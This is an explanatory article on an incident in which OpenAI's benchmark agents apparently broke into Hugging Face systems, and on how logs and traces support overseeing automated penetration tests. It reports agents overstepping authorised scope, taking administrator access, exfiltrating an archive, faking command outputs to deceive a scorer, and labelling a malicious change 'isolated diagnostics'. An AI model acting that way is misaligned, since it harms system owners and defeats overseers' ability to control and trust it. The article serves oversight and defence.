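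| Message board | The agents, writing to each other | How they divided the work and shared what they found | Conversations held elsewhere |
| About 17,600 recovered actions | The agent's logs on the sandbox | The course of the attack | The agents' main motive |
| Security alerts | OpenAI's monitoring tools | Unusual activity in its research systems | At first, any link to Hugging Face |

### Telling the agent from an intruder

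Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server.

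The two companies identified the attacker by comparing records, without an admission from any agent. This is much easier in an authorised test, because both sides know that a test is under way and the harness can supply commands, times and addresses the same day. In principle, the trace is enough to identify the source. The agent's own log mainly saves time, particularly when the agent works through another machine. If the client sees a strange login to FILE-02 from WEB-01, a log entry such as "working through WEB-01 from 10:15" points to the relevant part of the trace.

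The overseer should still check that part before telling the client that the activity was part of the test. If the agent wrongly claims an action as its own, the client could ignore a real intruder, which is worse than a false alarm.

### Stopping the agent

A record can help stop an agent only if somebody reads it in time and acts on it. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research environment. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as one of several signs that the company missed or failed to act on, though OpenAI says only that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

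Once the agents could run code on one Hugging Face machine, they gained administrative access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. An overseer who read the log the next morning would be too late. OpenAI now uses software to monitor agents' reasoning and actions as they work, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates, with hindsight, that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But people can receive a warning and decide to carry on, as happened with the June alert.

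A live trace that includes the agent's reasoning is the best source for deciding whether to stop the agent. The agent's log becomes more useful afterwards, because stopping an agent also stops its cleanup. Suppose an agent has taken R. Okafor's place and the overseer halts it at 11:10, four minutes after it turned on remote desktop on FILE-02. Remote desktop stays on and the test account still works. A person can see what to reverse from a change list with an undo step for each entry, provided the harness has been copying the list to storage the agent can't reach.

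Stopping also requires knowing which agents exist, since logs don't help with an agent that the overseer doesn't know is running. OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work involving the internal model's family by 23 July, but it found another version, with little traffic, on 29 July.

### Reconstructing what happened

OpenAI's transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. METR estimated the action times and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. With these estimates, METR could follow the message board from its first post, identify the agents that coordinated the attack, and show that more than 90 percent of the agents then active on the board quickly joined in. It could not explain why a large share of them stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

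Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because environment resets had wiped recent history. To estimate how much was missing, METR took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. It concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

At least 96 of the remaining transcripts, or about 7 percent, contained commands or outputs that agents had faked. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears with the output "SPOOFTEST". The agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

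OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but METR found altered outputs in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both statements could be true if OpenAI means edits to logs it had already stored, because METR found no successful edits of that kind either. The distinction matters little to an overseer, because a log that contains a false output is a false record even if it is never edited.

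The agents' motives were harder to establish than their actions. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their tasks. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. An AI model classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' runs, though METR did not check these labels in detail. The large overlap shows how easily someone who saw only the agents' actions could pick the wrong motive.

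In this case, the stored reasoning recorded why the agents acted, as a "purpose" field in an action log would. It also recorded what they knew about their authority. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A separate log would have added little for an investigator who found that sentence, but finding it could be hard because the transcripts were often millions of tokens long.

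No record of a run can show why a model was inclined to behave this way. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to determine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would address it. This could take weeks or months and requires records of the training. OpenAI reviewed some of its training records and found that the internal model had probed beyond its permitted environment increasingly often during one training run and was sometimes rewarded for it.

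### Fabricated material

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how AI analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events let the company reconstruct the attack's timeline within hours, trace which credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity.

Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem, summarised it for SANS, a security training organisation. He writes that the events were full of agents' monologues and of benchmark code that looked like rootkits. The agents had not meant this material to mislead anyone, but responders had to treat each piece as possibly real. The leading commercial models refused to help analyse it because they couldn't distinguish a responder from an attacker, so the team ran an open model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines.

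More text from an agent therefore doesn't necessarily make its actions easier to understand. In a penetration test, the harness can reduce the problem by keeping the agent's notes and spare code off the client's machines, and by recording a hash of every file the agent puts there so responders can recognise those files.

### Notifying those affected

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' likely involvement on 20 July. OpenAI (2026) published a notice the next day and added updates on 29 July and 26 August. The agents had also used one person's account at a storage service to hold files, and had taken over a sandbox that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal confirmed that its own platform was intact, so the customer had the greatest need to know about the sandbox.

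A trace lists the addresses an agent contacted and the credentials it used. Someone still has to find out who owns them, and an address may identify only the hosting company. The trace also may not show what the agent took. In one case, an agent encrypted a private archive and uploaded it in five parts to a public dataset. An outsider would see five unreadable files. With a log entry such as "copy of a private archive, in five parts, with the key stored here", the owner would know what the agent had taken and whether anyone else could read it.

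The list of people to notify should start from the addresses and credentials in the trace, because the agent's log may omit a victim. The log can then add details that are difficult to recover from commands, namely which data the agent opened, what copies it made and which side effects it noticed.

### Confirming cleanup

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, shut down six groups of containers and disabled 311 repositories that had carried messages. These counts cover only what the responders found, and checking that they found everything requires comparing the systems with their earlier state. OpenAI also began to rebuild the affected systems.

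The day before, agents running on a different internal model had found secret keys that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to regain administrator access. People searching for accounts and programs can easily miss a key in a text file, but the agent that put it there is well placed to list it.

Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because its staff couldn't tell the benchmark code from real rootkits. Rebuilding would have been right even if the agents had left a list of their changes, because nobody should trust an intruder's account of what is safe to keep. After a penetration test, however, the client can delete the items on the agent's list and investigate only the discrepancies, provided the operator has checked the list against the trace and the machines. The trace and the log are not enough to confirm that a deletion worked,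 because it may fail after both have recorded it.

### The case for records outside the agent

Some people want the harness to keep the record because a log matters most when an agent has done something wrong, which is also when the agent has most reason to leave it out. Some of the labels the agents wrote at Hugging Face were plainly misleading. One agent submitted a malicious change to a private code repository with the description "isolated diagnostics". A log made up of such descriptions would be useless even if it were complete.

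At least 20 percent of the agents in METR's transcripts expressed a clear interest in tampering with those transcripts. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and rarely seemed concerned with human readers. This suggests that an agent could be more evasive in a record that affects its score than in one it believes nobody will grade. That could be a problem for developers who train an agent to keep a log, because they have to grade the log at some point.

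The faked outputs are a reason to capture events further from the agent, rather than to distrust external records altogether. A harness that stores whatever the agent's machine returns is reliable only if that machine is sound, while a log on the target or at the edge of the network doesn't depend on it. External capture also works with any model and needs no training, so an operator can use it today.

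Supporters can add that a second model can read long traces and summarise them. METR tried this on a large scale, using roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits, or about $300 per transcript, though the sum also covered the message board. The analysis agents produced over a thousand pages, overlooked a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two datasets. One of them summarised the "isolated diagnostics" episode without making clear that the change was malicious. METR still believes the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without these agents.

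### The case for a trained disposition

The opposing view is that no harness records everything. The harness records that the inventory tool ran on FILE-02, but not that the tool left a temporary file there. METR found that agents had also exchanged files through outside services that its copy of the message board didn't cover. An agent disposed to write down what it does will do so wherever it works, including in places nobody thought to monitor. Because it writes at the time, it can also record why it created an account, which a second model has to guess from the surrounding text.

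The same disposition could prompt an agent to alert a person. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and a message to a person from any one of them might have ended it. If each had independently had a 1 percent chance of sending one, the chance of at least one message would have been 1 − 0.99<sup>700</sup>, or about 99.9 percent. None of them sent one, and METR found only three to six that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone.

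The best reply to the argument is that the agents in that calculation were not independent, since about 95 percent of them ran on the same model. A disposition missing in one copy is likely to be missing in all of them, whereas a recording made from outside, like a camera's, doesn't depend on the agents' disposition. If training did succeed, however, every copy would have the disposition, which would help the overseer. The agents' second reason for silence is easier to fix, because the harness can give them an address to write to.

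These agents could keep records. One handed over a file of notes on the group's findings and projects when its successor asked for them. Others backed up their notes in case of a reset, and one built an automatic log of resets. But these records served the agents' own aims, so they are weak evidence that the same agents would document their changes for a client.

The agents' idea of who could give approval was less reassuring. One wanted to email a dataset's owner and asked for consent on the message board. Another agent refused on ethical grounds, and the first one obeyed. If the second agent had agreed, a truthful log would have read "approved", although no person had approved it. An agent's log can record the authority the agent believed it had, but the harness should accept an approval only from a named person.

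### Reconciling the two

To reconcile the records, the overseer uses the external record to establish what happened and the agent's log to explain it. The overseer, or software acting for them, tries to match every log entry to an event in the external record, and every event that changed something to a log entry.

| Agent's log | External record | What it may mean | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
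| Entry | Matching event | The action took place; the stated purpose is still only a claim | Check the authority for it |
| Entry | No event | The agent invented it, or the external record has a gap | Look at the target machine |
| No entry | Event | The agent left it out | Treat it as an open change and ask why |
| No entry | No event | Nothing happened, or both records missed it | Compare the machine before and after |

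Suppose the agent on FILE-02 writes, "The inventory tool saved a temporary file with account names. I have deleted it." The trace contains the command that ran the tool and a deletion, but no record of the file being created. A strict program would mark the first sentence as unsupported, even though the agent has reported something that the harness could not record and that the client's administrator can confirm from the server. An unmatched entry should therefore be checked before it affects the score.

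METR's test with 100 messages also started from text that the agents had written and used it to measure what was missing from the transcripts. The external record is usually more reliable than the agents' own text, but each can expose gaps in the other.

The method fails when the two records share a source. An operator might tell a client that all 60 entries in the agent's log match the trace, but a match is almost guaranteed if the harness drafted those entries from the trace or the agent wrote them by rereading its own session. An agent that logged "SPOOFTEST" as the result of its command would also have passed, because the false output was in both records. Before relying on a high match rate, a client should ask where each record came from and whether the comparison also checked each event for a matching log entry, since only that check reveals omissions.

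A log can also make a test look more complete than it was. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* tested 13 open-source penetration-testing systems and found that 8 reported a nonexistent flag on at least one challenge. Some had mistaken an encoded string for the flag. Switching to a stronger model did not remove the problem. An agent that makes this mistake may stop early, and its log will accurately record that it judged the test finished. The client would then receive a clean report even though the test never reached most of the network.

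### How many events to check

An execution log can run to hundreds of thousands of lines, so few overseers will read one from end to end. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* reports that more than 15 people spent four months reviewing just over 1,500 logs by hand. If they had all worked full time, each would have finished little more than one log a day.

An overseer could instead check a random sample. Take an invented run with 40,000 events, 20 of which are actions that the agent should have logged and didn't. The overseer picks 200 events at random and looks for each in the agent's log. Each pick has a 20 in 40,000 chance of being one of the omissions, so the chance of finding at least one is

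1 − (1 − 20/40,000)<sup>200</sup> ≈ 9.5 percent.

Nine times out of ten, the overseer would find nothing wrong. At two minutes per event, that result would have taken almost seven hours.

Most events in a run only read data. Suppose software can pick out the 400 events that changed a system, and all 20 omissions are among them. A random sample of 200 of those events would contain ten omissions on average, and the chance of it containing none would be less than one in a million.

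| Events sampled from | Omissions among them | Chance that 200 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40,000 | 20 | About 10% | About 5,600 |
| The 400 that changed something | 20 | Over 99.9999% | About 55 |

With only 400 events left, the overseer might as well check them all.

The improvement depends entirely on the filter. If scripts hide ten of the 20 changes, the filter will miss those ten, and more checks won't find them. The overseer would find about five omissions in 200 checks and estimate ten in total, half the true number. An accurate agent's log might mention a change that the filter missed, and the target's own records could also help. It also makes sense to check every instance of some events, such as new administrator accounts, use of credentials and contact with addresses outside the scope, because one of these may matter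 more than the other 399 changes together.

### What buyers are advised to ask for

Advice for organisations that buy automated tests has begun to cover records. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Best Practices to Achieve the Benefits of Agentic AI in Pentesting* (2026) advises buyers to require a "complete, immutable audit log explaining why the agent made every decision". It also calls for a button that stops the agent at once, and for a person to approve any ambiguous or high-risk action and anything the agent does after breaking in. Under the guidance, the vendor must mask personal data in prompts, logs and reports, and the contract must cover liability for what the AI does on its own. The document is not a certification scheme, and it mentions OWASP only as an example of a testing methodology that buyers can ask about.

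An immutable log can still contain false entries, and the agent usually supplies the explanation of "why". Such a log would have preserved "isolated diagnostics" unchanged. A buyer can get more from the requirement by asking for separate records of the commands and the explanations, and for the results of comparing them.

Kaplan (2026), in *Agentic AI Pen Testing*, recommends that a second set of tools or a person reproduce each finding from a clean starting point. The evidence should include recordings, requests and responses, and a chain of custody, which documents who has held it. Kaplan runs Synack, which sells testing by AI and human researchers together, so he has a commercial interest in concluding that people should check the AI's work. But reproducing a finding is a stronger check than reading about it, because it doesn't rely on either of the agent's records.

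Both sets of advice focus on whether the agent stayed under control and whether its findings are real. Neither covers listing the changes the agent made or proving that it reversed them, which human testers have long been expected to do under PTES. Until such guidance covers both, a buyer can use the rules of engagement to require a change list from the agent, a trace stored where the agent can't alter it, and a comparison of the two that includes the client's own machines.
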